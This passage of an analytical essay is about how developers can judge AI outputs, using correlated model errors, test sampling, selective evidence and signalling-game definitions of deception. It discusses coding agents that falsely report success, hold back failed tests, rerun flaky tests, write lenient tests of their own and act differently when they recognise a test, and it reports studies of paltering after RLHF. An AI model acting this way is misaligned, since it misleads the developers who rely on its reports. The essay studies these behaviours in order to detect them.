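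Suppose a developer asks a model in ten separate sessions what is making a program crash. Eight answers give the date-reading code as the cause, each in different words, one gives the network and one gives the memory. Comparing only the wording gives ten different answers, with an entropy of 3.32 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning reduces the entropy to 0.92 bits, and it would be 0 if all ten gave the date-reading code as the cause.

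High semantic entropy is a good sign that the model is guessing, but low semantic entropy is weaker evidence that the answer is true, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect arbitrary errors, not consistent ones.

Taking a vote among repeated answers has the same weakness. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as the number of answers grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority of three answers will be right only 35% of the time, and larger votes will do worse. But if the 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right one will nearly always win a large vote.

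Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check on their four models. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. This reduced errors in every model but also discarded some correct answers.

The invented model that knows half the answers shows why. If it guesses at random among ten possible answers, two guesses at the same question will match one time in ten, so the check removes 45 of its 50 guesses on average. Correct answers fall from 55 to 50.5, wrong ones fall from 45 to 4.5, and the share of given answers that are right rises from 55% to 92%. A developer who compares models only by the number of correct answers would still have a reason to leave the check out. When the researchers stated the penalty for errors in the questions, the check improved every model's score at every penalty level.

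### Agreement between models

A developer might instead ask a different model, hoping it won't share the first one's mistakes. Suppose a model outputs "safe" with a probability of 0.8 when a code change is safe to release, and 0.4 when it isn't. A single "safe" answer then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If a second model has the same rates and its errors are independent, the probability that both output "safe" is 0.64 for a safe change and 0.16 for an unsafe one, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the second model always gives the same answer as the first, the ratio is still 2.

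| How the second model behaves | Likelihood ratio of two "safe" answers | Probability of "safe", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 4 | 80% |
| Repeats the first half the time, otherwise independent | 2.6 | 72% |
| Always repeats the first | 2 | 67% |
| Repeats the first when the change is unsafe, otherwise independent | 1.6 | 62% |

In the last row, two "safe" answers are weaker evidence of safety than one. The models make their mistakes about unsafe changes together, so the second model never catches one. They disagree only when the change is safe, so disagreement would be stronger evidence of safety than two "safe" answers. The example is extreme, but it shows why the developer needs to know how often models are wrong together as well as how often each is wrong.

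In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice answers to measure how often models make the same mistakes. The Helm set covered 71 models, and the Hugging Face set covered 349. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from choosing wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which had more options, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

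Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who replaces two mediocre models with two good ones will see fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to both.

Random choice is probably too low a baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Strangers may also fall for the same trick question. This affects how we explain the agreement more than how much it matters in practice, because two models that both choose the tempting answer will mislead the developer whether they learned it from the same text or the question's wording favoured it.

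Shared errors also affect models that check other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge, because mistakes they shared with it were counted as correct. It also underrated stronger models by counting their correct answers as wrong wherever the judge was wrong. So when a second model approves an agent's work, it may be partly because the two make the same mistakes.

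Later studies have found even stronger effects in some fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires an answer key. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a reader who trusted the majority would have missed many answers that some model got right.

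*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* gives a formula for the number of independent votes to which N correlated ones are equivalent:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. If ρ is 0.6, fifteen models are worth about 1.6 independent votes, and no number of models would be worth more than 1.7.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about this size when it tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging 15 independent errors should reduce their typical size by a factor of about 3.9, but the measured factor was 1.00, so averaging didn't help. Mistakes in the answer key could have produced some of the correlation,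 but removing the suspect questions made little difference.

Choosing models from different families may not solve the problem. The same study found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models agreed on errors more often than they would if their errors were independent, by 10.3 percentage points for models with a shared training history and 11.6 points for models without one. These results conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that models from the same company were more similar to each other, perhaps because the studies used different models and questions.

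*BioEVAL* (2026) found another obstacle when it tested 21 models on bioengineering questions. The strongest reasoning models tended to get the same questions right. Some weaker models had quite different patterns of correct answers, but they weren't accurate enough to help much in a vote.

This weakens Bell's comparison with human experts, at least where it relies on consensus. A developer would often learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as running the intended tests on a fresh copy of the code, than from asking another model to read the same report. The second model can't detect that a test was deleted if the report doesn't mention the deletion.

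### From tests to ordinary use

Each of these estimates depends on which past cases the developer compares the present one to, a choice philosophers call the reference-class problem. Suppose that 700 of an agent's 1,000 past success reports were true, but only 6 of the 12 that concerned payment software. A new report about payments belongs to both groups. The smaller group is more similar to the new case, but with only 12 reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The larger group gives a more precise rate, but for a mixture of tasks that may not resemble this one. There is no formula for how narrow the group should be, though knowing why payments might be harder would help the developer choose.

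Tests of AI systems raise the same problem. Test questions usually have clear answers and come with all the necessary files, while real requests are often vague. A model's test results are a good guide to its reliability in use only if the differences between the two settings don't affect how often it is right. Even if the tasks were identical, a model may recognise that it is being tested and answer differently.

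This is called evaluation awareness. Researchers often measure it by looking for statements about being tested in the text a model writes before it answers, so they may miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. One run doesn't establish a typical rate, but it shows that the rate can change a lot during training, so a measurement from an early version of a model may not apply to the finished one.

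How much this matters depends on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose that the coding agent reports success after 60% of its failures in ordinary use, but after only 10% when it recognises a test. Suppose also that the rest of its behaviour stays the same. A developer who estimated its false-success rate from tests would then get these results:

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Measured false-success rate | Estimated probability that a reported fix works |
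|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59% | 71% |
| 20.6% | 50% | 74% |
| 80% | 20% | 88% |

In ordinary use, the probability is 70%. When the agent recognises 20.6% of tests, the test results overstate this probability by only about four points, even though the agent behaves very differently when it recognises a test. The error becomes serious if the agent recognises most tests.

Some devices behave differently when they are being tested, though thermometers don't. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Examining the cars more carefully under the same test conditions would not have revealed how much they polluted on the road.

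A developer can measure how reliable a coding agent's reports are by checking a sample from its ordinary work. The developer could pick one report in ten at random after the agent has finished and test the code independently. The agent couldn't know which reports would be picked, and the sample would come from the tasks the developer cares about. If the agent wrote 1,000 success reports in a year, the developer would check 100 of them and could estimate the share that were accurate with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If the company replaced the underlying model halfway through the year, the margin for the new model would be wider, because only the later reports would come from it.

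## True statements selected to persuade

A coding agent can't mention everything that happened during a repair, so it chooses what to report. A developer who checks one report in ten can pick the reports at random, but nothing makes the agent's choice random. Suppose that 31 of 43 tests passed and the agent reports that "the login, search and export tests pass". The developer could check this statement and find nothing false, even though it omits the 12 tests that didn't pass.

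Selected evidence consists of true statements chosen from a larger set for their effect. A defence lawyer does this deliberately, while a model may do it as a result of its training, whether or not it has a purpose of its own.

Evidence can also be one-sided when nobody is trying to persuade. *Categorizing Selection Effects* retells an ancient story about Diagoras, who saw paintings of sailors who had prayed to Poseidon and survived shipwrecks. He asked where the pictures were of those who had prayed and drowned. There were none, because drowned sailors can't commission paintings. The missing cases mislead as a lawyer's omissions do, but a lawyer can also adapt to what the jury seems to find convincing.

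### Updating on the choice as well as the statement

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements, and points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The stamp is evidence for a diamond, but if you take each such statement at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make you believe anything. Yudkowsky's solution is to update on both the stamp and the fact that a speaker with a certain rule for choosing statements mentioned it.

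His essay illustrates this with a coin, changed slightly here to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and you consider these equally likely. An advocate who wants you to think it is biased watches ten tosses and shows you three heads whenever at least three come up.

At face value, each head is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 times as probable with the biased coin, so three heads have a likelihood ratio of 1.4³, or 2.74. But the advocate can show three heads whenever the ten tosses include at least three. This happens 99.8% of the time with the biased coin and 94.5% of the time with the fair one, so the correct ratio is only 1.06. Other rules would give other answers:

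| How the advocate chose the three heads | Likelihood ratio for bias | Probability of bias, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| He named three tosses in advance, and all were heads | 2.74 | 73% |
| He shows three heads whenever he has them | 1.06 | 51% |
| He shows every head, and there were only three | 0.08 | 7% |

You see the same three heads in every row. If the advocate follows the rule in the second row and doesn't show three heads, that is strong evidence against his claim, because this result is about 34 times as probable with the fair coin.

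Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which has money behind it. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it. If the host always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick and that has no money behind it, switching to door 3 is better. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching is a mistake.

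A coding agent can select which test runs to report, just as it can select which facts to report. Some tests are "flaky", meaning they pass or fail unpredictably on the same code. Suppose one passes on 90% of runs if the fix works and 30% of runs if it doesn't. A single pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the fix. If the agent reruns the test up to ten times and reports only a pass, a bad fix will produce a pass to report 97% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.03. A developer who reads "the test passes" needs to know how many times the agent ran it, which the log should show.

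### What it means when an advocate stops

In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that your estimate should rise with each point the clever arguer makes, since an arguer with a bad case would have run out of points sooner. It should then drop sharply when he finishes, because you learn that he has no more.

The coin example illustrates how large the drop can be. Suppose the advocate shows his heads one at a time until he has shown them all. After the sixth head, you know only that there were at least six, which raises the probability of bias to 69%. If he then stops, you know there were exactly six, and the probability falls to 49%. Someone who took the six heads at face value would have multiplied the odds of bias by 1.4⁶, or about 7.5.

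This suggests comparing an argument with the best one the speaker could have made if the claim were true. An agent that had fixed a bug and passed all 43 tests could easily have said so, so a report that names only three passing tests somewhat lowers the chance that it did. Another commenter added that you can learn something before the speaker finishes, because people usually put their best points first. The method requires knowing which side the speaker is on, because someone who secretly wants you to reject the box could deliberately give bad arguments for it.

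### When selected evidence is better than random evidence

Selection can also make evidence more useful. When a textbook author leaves out confusing experiments, students may reach sounder conclusions than they would from reading a random sample of the literature.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) found that even self-interested selection can help a reader who knows how much the sender had to choose from. It compared a random measurement with the highest of several. The highest is more informative if the measurement errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but less informative if they follow an exponential distribution, which produces very high values more often.

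Reporting only the best result makes the number too high, which a reader can correct, but may also make it less variable. Suppose an agent's score on a benchmark has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten runs will be about 15 points too high on average, but its standard deviation will be only about 6. A reader who subtracts 15 will have a better estimate than one random run would give. But if the agent ran the benchmark only once, subtracting 15 will make the estimate much worse.

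This kind of correction is much less useful when the results have a ceiling. A coin flip can't do better than heads, and a test can't do better than pass. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, prove that when there are finitely many possible results, and every result can occur whatever the truth is, selected evidence eventually becomes worthless as the number of results to choose from grows, because every sender can show the best ones. Reports of passing tests are closer to this case than to measurements with normal errors, where the best of an enormous number would reveal the truth almost exactly.

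### When silence is informative

A sender can also leave out unfavourable evidence without replacing it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that this shouldn't work.

Suppose a client is comparing contractors. Each contractor has run ten acceptance tests on their own work and can prove how many passed. Scores from 0 to 10 are equally common, and every contractor wants the client to think their score is high.

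1. If the client assumed that silent contractors had an average score of 5, everyone with 6 or more would gain by showing their results.
2. The client would then realise that silent contractors had between 0 and 5, an average of 2.5. So those with 3, 4 or 5 would show their results too.
3. Silence would now mean a score between 0 and 2, an average of 1, and those with 2 would speak up.
4. Silence would now mean 0 or 1, an average of 0.5, so those with 1 would also do better to disclose.
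5. Only contractors with 0 have nothing to gain by disclosing, so the client can treat silence as a score of 0.

Economists call this process unravelling. People reason this way on a small scale when they read "top 400 in a national competition" on a résumé. The applicant would have written "top 300" if they could, so they probably placed between 301st and 400th.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the client can check the claims. Otherwise a contractor with 0 could claim 10, and the client would need a different theory, for messages that nobody can check.

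The client must also know that the contractors have the facts. If only half of them ran the tests, those with scores from 0 to 4 can hide among the contractors who never ran them, and the client's best estimate for a silent contractor is about 4.1 instead of 0. Similarly, an agent whose report doesn't mention tests may have seen them fail or may never have run them.

Clients must also be sceptical of silence. If they kept assuming that silent contractors had a score of 5, contractors with scores of 0 to 4 would stay silent, and clients would overestimate them by 3 points on average. Farina and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) in which senders concealed unfavourable evidence because receivers were not sceptical enough when shown nothing. Field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades have also found more concealment than the theory predicts.

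Contractors in the example disclose because they would lose something by staying silent. A language model would have to get that incentive from training. If the people who compare its responses give lower ratings to reports that omit the number of failed tests, training should favour reports that include it. If they trust a confident report despite the omission, as people in experiments tend to, the model may learn to leave the number out.

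### An experiment on silence and selection

The contractors could show all ten results, but an agent's report has room for only a few. An agent that has to choose may never need to be silent. Farina and colleagues compared the two situations in an experiment with 414 students.

In each round, an urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A and 10% were marked D, and the yellow urn had these proportions reversed. The remaining balls in both urns were marked B or C. The sender saw the urn's colour and some randomly drawn balls, and could show up to one or up to three of them to a receiver but couldn't misreport them. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this number was higher, and receivers earned more, on average, when it was more accurate. Both knew how many balls the sender had.

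Senders who had only as many balls as they could show held back about a third of them. Those who had 10 or 50 nearly always showed as many as they could, mostly their best ones. Receivers partly allowed for this. When a sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, the average answer was 82%, the same as the odds rule gives for a random A. When the sender had 50 balls to choose from, the average answer to an A was 64%. A sample of 50 from the yellow urn includes at least one A about 99.5% of the time, so if every sender had shown their best ball, the right answer would have been barely above 50%.

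In the version with 50 balls and room for three, however, about 17% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often held them back when it was yellow. They earned about 51 points a round, against 65 for the senders who showed their best balls regardless. The researchers call these people "deception averse". Their restraint made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts, so a reader who assumed that every sender always showed their best balls would have been too sceptical.

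Most receivers had the opposite problem. Compared with the best answers given what senders actually did, these receivers' answers were about 10 to 15 points too high after complete silence and 5 to 12 points too high after selected balls. The errors were similar in size, but selection did more harm overall because receivers saw it in almost every round when senders had many balls. Silence occurred in only about a third of rounds even when senders had few.

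This also affects the choice of remedy. Requiring senders to show three balls would have changed almost nothing for senders with 50, who already showed three. Room to show more balls would have helped, as would a summary of all the sender's balls, although someone would have to verify it. "31 of 43 tests pass" is a similar summary because the agent can't choose which tests to mention, though it may have chosen which tests to write.

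### Choosing the inquiry in advance

An advocate can also persuade by choosing what to investigate and then reporting every finding. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this strategy using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge begins with a 30% probability that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as probable as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction either way. She can choose any method of inquiry, but the judge knows the method and she must report the result. With no inquiry the judge never convicts, and with a perfect one the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better than both by designing an inquiry that always identifies the guilty but also gives the result "guilty" for three-sevenths of the innocent:

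| Out of 100 defendants | Guilty | Innocent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is "guilty" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Result is "innocent" | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the result is "guilty", the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor gets a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge fully understands her method and reasons correctly. She can't do better, because the judge's beliefs after the inquiry must average to the original 30%. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 50%, so the judge can convict in at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of cases.

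The judge gains nothing from this inquiry, because following its results is right 70% of the time (30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals per 100 cases), the same as acquitting everyone.

A coding agent that writes its own tests is in a similar position to the prosecutor. Suppose 30% of its fixes work and the developer releases any code that is at least 50% likely to work. The agent could get 60% of its fixes released by writing tests that pass every working fix and three-sevenths of the broken ones, even if it reports every result honestly. The agent doesn't have to plan this, since training that rewards accepted work might favour tests that are just good enough to satisfy the developer.

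One defence is to require stronger evidence before releasing code. If the developer releases code only when it is at least 90% likely to work, the agent can get at most a third of its fixes released, using tests that pass only about 5% of bad fixes. But the developer has to know how the tests behave, whereas the judge in the example is assumed to know the equivalent. The developer can learn some of this by deliberately breaking the code and counting how often the agent's tests fail.

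### Paltering after training on human feedback

The advocates discussed so far knew what they wanted. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether training a model to satisfy users produces similar behaviour. One behaviour it measures is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. In one example, an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks.

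The main experiment used 1,200 shopping scenarios. The assistant had complete or partial information about each product, while the customer could see only the price. The researchers compared two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate satisfaction. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each response was misleading, and how.

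The training raised satisfaction, with more than 80% of responses now receiving the top rating, but paltering increased by 57.8%. Paltering also became more harmful to customers. On the study's measure of how well purchases served them, the estimated loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. This may be because customers find true statements harder to discount than vague or unsupported ones, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

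The same training also made false statements more common. Before the training, Llama-3-8b generated the claim that a product had the feature a customer wanted in 87.5% of cases where the product had it and 11.8% of cases where it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 7.4. Afterwards, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%, a ratio of 1.4.

The shopping figure is probably a poor guide to an ordinary assistant, because the models are small and old and the scenarios put the customer's satisfaction in direct conflict with the truth. Paltering also rose in the other two sets of questions, by 7.9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios and by 4.1% on political questions. People barely agreed with one another about which responses were misleading (between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although o3-mini matched the majority's judgement 70% to 90% of the time.

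Paltering also increased by 9.7% when the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to serve both the user and a company whose interests conflicted with the user's, and by 11.5% when they told it to reason step by step before answering. A user who can't see a model's instructions may therefore not know that it is acting as someone else's advocate.

### How persuasive AI systems are

An advocate who knows more facts has more to select from. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Each participant in the main experiment rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers measured the change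 against a control group that chatted with a model about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

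The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching led them to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a further experiment that measured behaviour instead of opinion, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children.

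More claims would help a reader who could check them and knew what the AI had left out. In Farina and colleagues' model, letting the sender present more evidence always makes communication more informative if the stock of available evidence stays the same. But an AI's stock is enormous, and nobody in a 14-minute conversation can check several hundred words per reply. The researchers had also prompted the AI to persuade by providing information, so even if each claim was correct, participants got their evidence from an advocate.

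A change of opinion after such a conversation shows that the AI is persuasive. Whether the change is also evidence for the policy depends on how far the AI could have moved the same person by arguing against the policy. If it could have moved them equally far in either direction, their being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for or against the policy.

### Whether a very able arguer's case is worth anything

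This reasoning suggests that a convincing argument from a sufficiently able arguer is almost no evidence for its conclusion. An ordinary arguer might be able to argue convincingly for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a convincing argument from them has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If an abler arguer can do so for 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones, the ratio is 1.04. A reader who knows these rates should barely change their mind in response to the abler arguer, however good the argument seems.

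A reader who checks a step of an argument no longer has to trust the arguer about that step. If a model gives a valid proof of a theorem, the theorem is true regardless of the model's abilities or training. The number of other proofs the model considered doesn't matter either, because one valid proof is enough and no omitted fact could make it invalid.

But most arguments are not proofs. A reader who has confirmed every fact in a case for a policy still doesn't know what the other side would add. Similarly, confirming that the three heads really were heads doesn't show how the other flips landed. Yudkowsky nonetheless warns against dismissing an unwelcome argument just because someone selected it. A reader who already knows the best evidence on both sides has no reason to suspect further omissions, and should give the facts their ordinary weight. Selected facts are most likely to mislead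 a reader who hears only one side of an unfamiliar question.

In that case it helps to hear from an opposing advocate. Yudkowsky says courts depend on this, because the two sides together have a motive to present all the evidence. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes to choose between, but many real problems have more than two sides. A developer could ask one model to defend a repair and another to find faults in it, though both may overlook the same things.

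An agent's report often mixes claims that the developer can test directly with claims that the agent's chosen examples can't establish. The developer can test "The program crashed because it read dates in the wrong order, and it no longer does" by running the program on the date that caused the crash. But if the agent supports "Nothing else has changed" by pointing to three features that still work, a fourth that it didn't mention may be broken. To check that claim, the developer needs the full list of changes, or tests that someone other than the agent selected.

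Checking has limits even for a proof, because a skilled arguer can look for one whose flaw the reader will miss. If a reader misses the flaw in 5% of bad arguments, an arguer who privately tries 50 different ones has a 92% chance of finding at least one that gets through. The reader sees only that one, and may think their record of catching 95% of errors applies to it. A program that checks every step of a formal proof should let far fewer flaws through, but someone still has to confirm that the statement it proved is the one the reader cares about.

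## What makes an output misleading or deceptive

A true statement can mislead, as when an advocate reports only selected coin tosses, and a false one can inform a reader who knows the sender's habits. So whether an output misleads can't depend only on whether its sentences are true. Looking instead at how the output changes the reader's probabilities raises another problem, because a statement that means only what it makes probable can never be false. After the coding agent reports success, the fix has about a 70% chance of working. "The bug is fixed" would then mean only that the fix has about a 70% chance of working, which is correct even when the bug is still there.

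The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* illustrates the puzzle with someone who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. A child could conclude that the speaker lies a fifth of the time, or that "dog" means "probably a dog, but possibly a tree".

### Sender-receiver games

Most attempts to solve the puzzle use a model from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). A sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each then gets a payoff that depends on the state and the act. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) gives the example of a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. Both are better off if he brings an umbrella only when it is raining. Any two sounds would work as her signals, as long as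 the couple settles on which one goes with rain.

Lewis assumed that the players were rational. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection or simple learning can produce the same kind of signaling system, because successful signals become more common. His account therefore covers bacteria as well as people. It may also apply to language models, since training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether or not the model intends anything.

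If the sender and receiver have completely opposed interests, informative signals don't last. The receiver would use any information against the sender, so the sender would do better to stop supplying it. Deception requires some overlap of interests, or at least a receiver who can't tell friendly senders from hostile ones.

In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms defined deception without mentioning beliefs or intentions:

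- **Misleading signal:** it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual.
- **Deceptive signal:** it misleads systematically, and this benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

He measured the benefit and the loss against what each player would have received if the receiver had known the actual state. The benefit takes the place of intention in traditional definitions. If senders gain from a misleading signal, the gain explains why they keep sending it, so it isn't just an accident.

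### Game 1

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis test the definition on a game from Skyrms's book. The females of an imagined animal species are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and the three types are equally common. A female signals to a male, who then chooses where to mate. The table lists her payoff first and his second.

| Female | On land | In water | On the beach |
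|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. Before receiving a signal, a male assigns each type a probability of 1/3. After receiving the shared signal, he assigns 1/2 to terrestrial, 1/2 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic. He chooses the beach because it will give him a payoff of 8, while land or water would give him only 5 on average.

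On Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female who sends this signal deceives the male, because the signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial when she is not. If he had known her type, their payoffs would have been 2 for her and 10 for him. Instead, she gets 10 and he gets 8. Skyrms used a version of this game to argue, against Kant, that a system could be stable even if everyone deceived all the time.

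The signal also raised the probability that she is amphibious, which is true. Fallis and Lewis compare it to a game in which a ball is under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities change to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. You now know more, and it would be strange to say that the empty cup misled you. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar objection to Skyrms's description of the female's signal as a half-truth: "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth."

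Skyrms's test also gives odd results when clues arrive one after another. Suppose the ball is under the first cup, and a clue moves your probabilities from a third each to 40%, 40% and 20%. By his definition, the clue misleads because it makes the second cup, which is empty, more probable. A second clue then moves them to 50%, 25% and 25%, and it misleads because it makes the empty third cup more probable. But together the two clues raise the first cup's probability from a third to a half and lower both of the others, so the pair doesn't mislead.

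Fallis and Lewis therefore propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. One measure of this is Godfrey-Smith's log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the actual state. Another is the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between each state's probability and its actual value (1 for the true state, 0 for the others). Lower scores mean greater accuracy on both. When the third cup turns out to be empty, the logarithmic measure falls from 1.58 to 1 and the Brier score falls from 0.67 to 0.5, whichever of the other two cups holds the ball.

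A coding agent would do the same as the amphibious female if it knew which one of three tests had failed but reported only that the search test passed. The developer might reasonably complain that the agent withheld useful information, but the report would have moved the developer's beliefs closer to the truth.

### When misleading is no accident

Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's idea that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they think he measured the benefit badly. In another of their games, a sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so Skyrms would call the signal deceptive. But the sender could get 12 from a signal that conveys nothing, so sending the misleading one looks more like a mistake than a strategy. The misleading signal also gives the sender less than the sender's average of 4.5 in that state, so under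 the usual model of evolution it should become rarer.

Skyrms's measure can also miss deception. Suppose a sender has only two signals for three states. In one state, the signal that fits best gives the sender a payoff of 2 and a misleading one gives 5, but both players would get 10 if the receiver knew the truth. The sender would prefer the receiver to know the truth, but the misleading signal will spread because it has a higher payoff than the other signal. A coding agent might be in this position if it had repaired part of a bug and its report form allowed only "fixed" and "not fixed".

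Their main example of genuine deception is a variation on Game 1. Terrestrial and amphibious females now have separate signals, but each type uses the other's signal two times in nine. When an amphibious female signals "terrestrial", the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. He still prefers the beach, and she gets a payoff of 10. Neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, so the behaviour can persist.

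The example is slightly awkward because the male goes to the beach either way, so she would also get 10 by signalling "amphibious". The system as a whole serves her well, but it is hard to see what she gains from the misleading signal in particular.

Fallis and Lewis use the example against two other definitions. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes uses of a signal that help maintain a signalling system from uses that would undermine it if they became more common, and counts the second kind as deceptive. When a male vervet monkey gives a false alarm call to keep a rival away, the call works only because most alarm calls have some connection with predators. False success reports seem to fit this definition too, since developers would eventually stop reading an agent's reports if it always claimed success.

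But in the variation on Game 1, amphibious females could signal "terrestrial" every time and males would still choose the beach, so the signal is not deceptive by Godfrey-Smith's test. His test also counts some signals as deceptive even though they make the truth more probable. For example, if amphibious females signalled "amphibious" more than eight times in nine, males who received that signal would start choosing the water, which would undermine the existing arrangement.

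Gregory McWhirter defines deception in terms of misuse. A receiver often knows only how senders behave on average, and an individual can exploit this by using a signal differently from the rest. If most people say "I love you" only when it is true, someone who says it insincerely benefits from their honesty. Fallis and Lewis object that a whole population can mislead in the same way, in which case no individual departs from the average. This objection seems important for AI because thousands of developers may be using copies of one model that all report success in the same circumstances.

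An individual can also misuse a signal without misleading anyone. Suppose a receiver thinks three states are equally likely, and a signal normally changes their probabilities to 40%, 40% and 20%. One unusual sender never uses the signal in the third state, so a receiver who knew this would give the first two states 50% each. When this sender uses the signal in the first state, a receiver who doesn't know this gives the true state 40%, which is too low but closer to the truth than the 33% it gave before.

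A defender of Godfrey-Smith could reply that the variation on Game 1 isn't deception, because the misleading signal doesn't change what the male does. The example of the unusual sender is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on whether the variation counts as deception.

### The firefly and the seeker

Requiring a loss of accuracy also has an awkward consequence. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a male who enters an area expecting to find a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. As long as only mates flash, a flash raises the probability of a mate to 1. The first predator to imitate the flash therefore misleads him badly and eats him.

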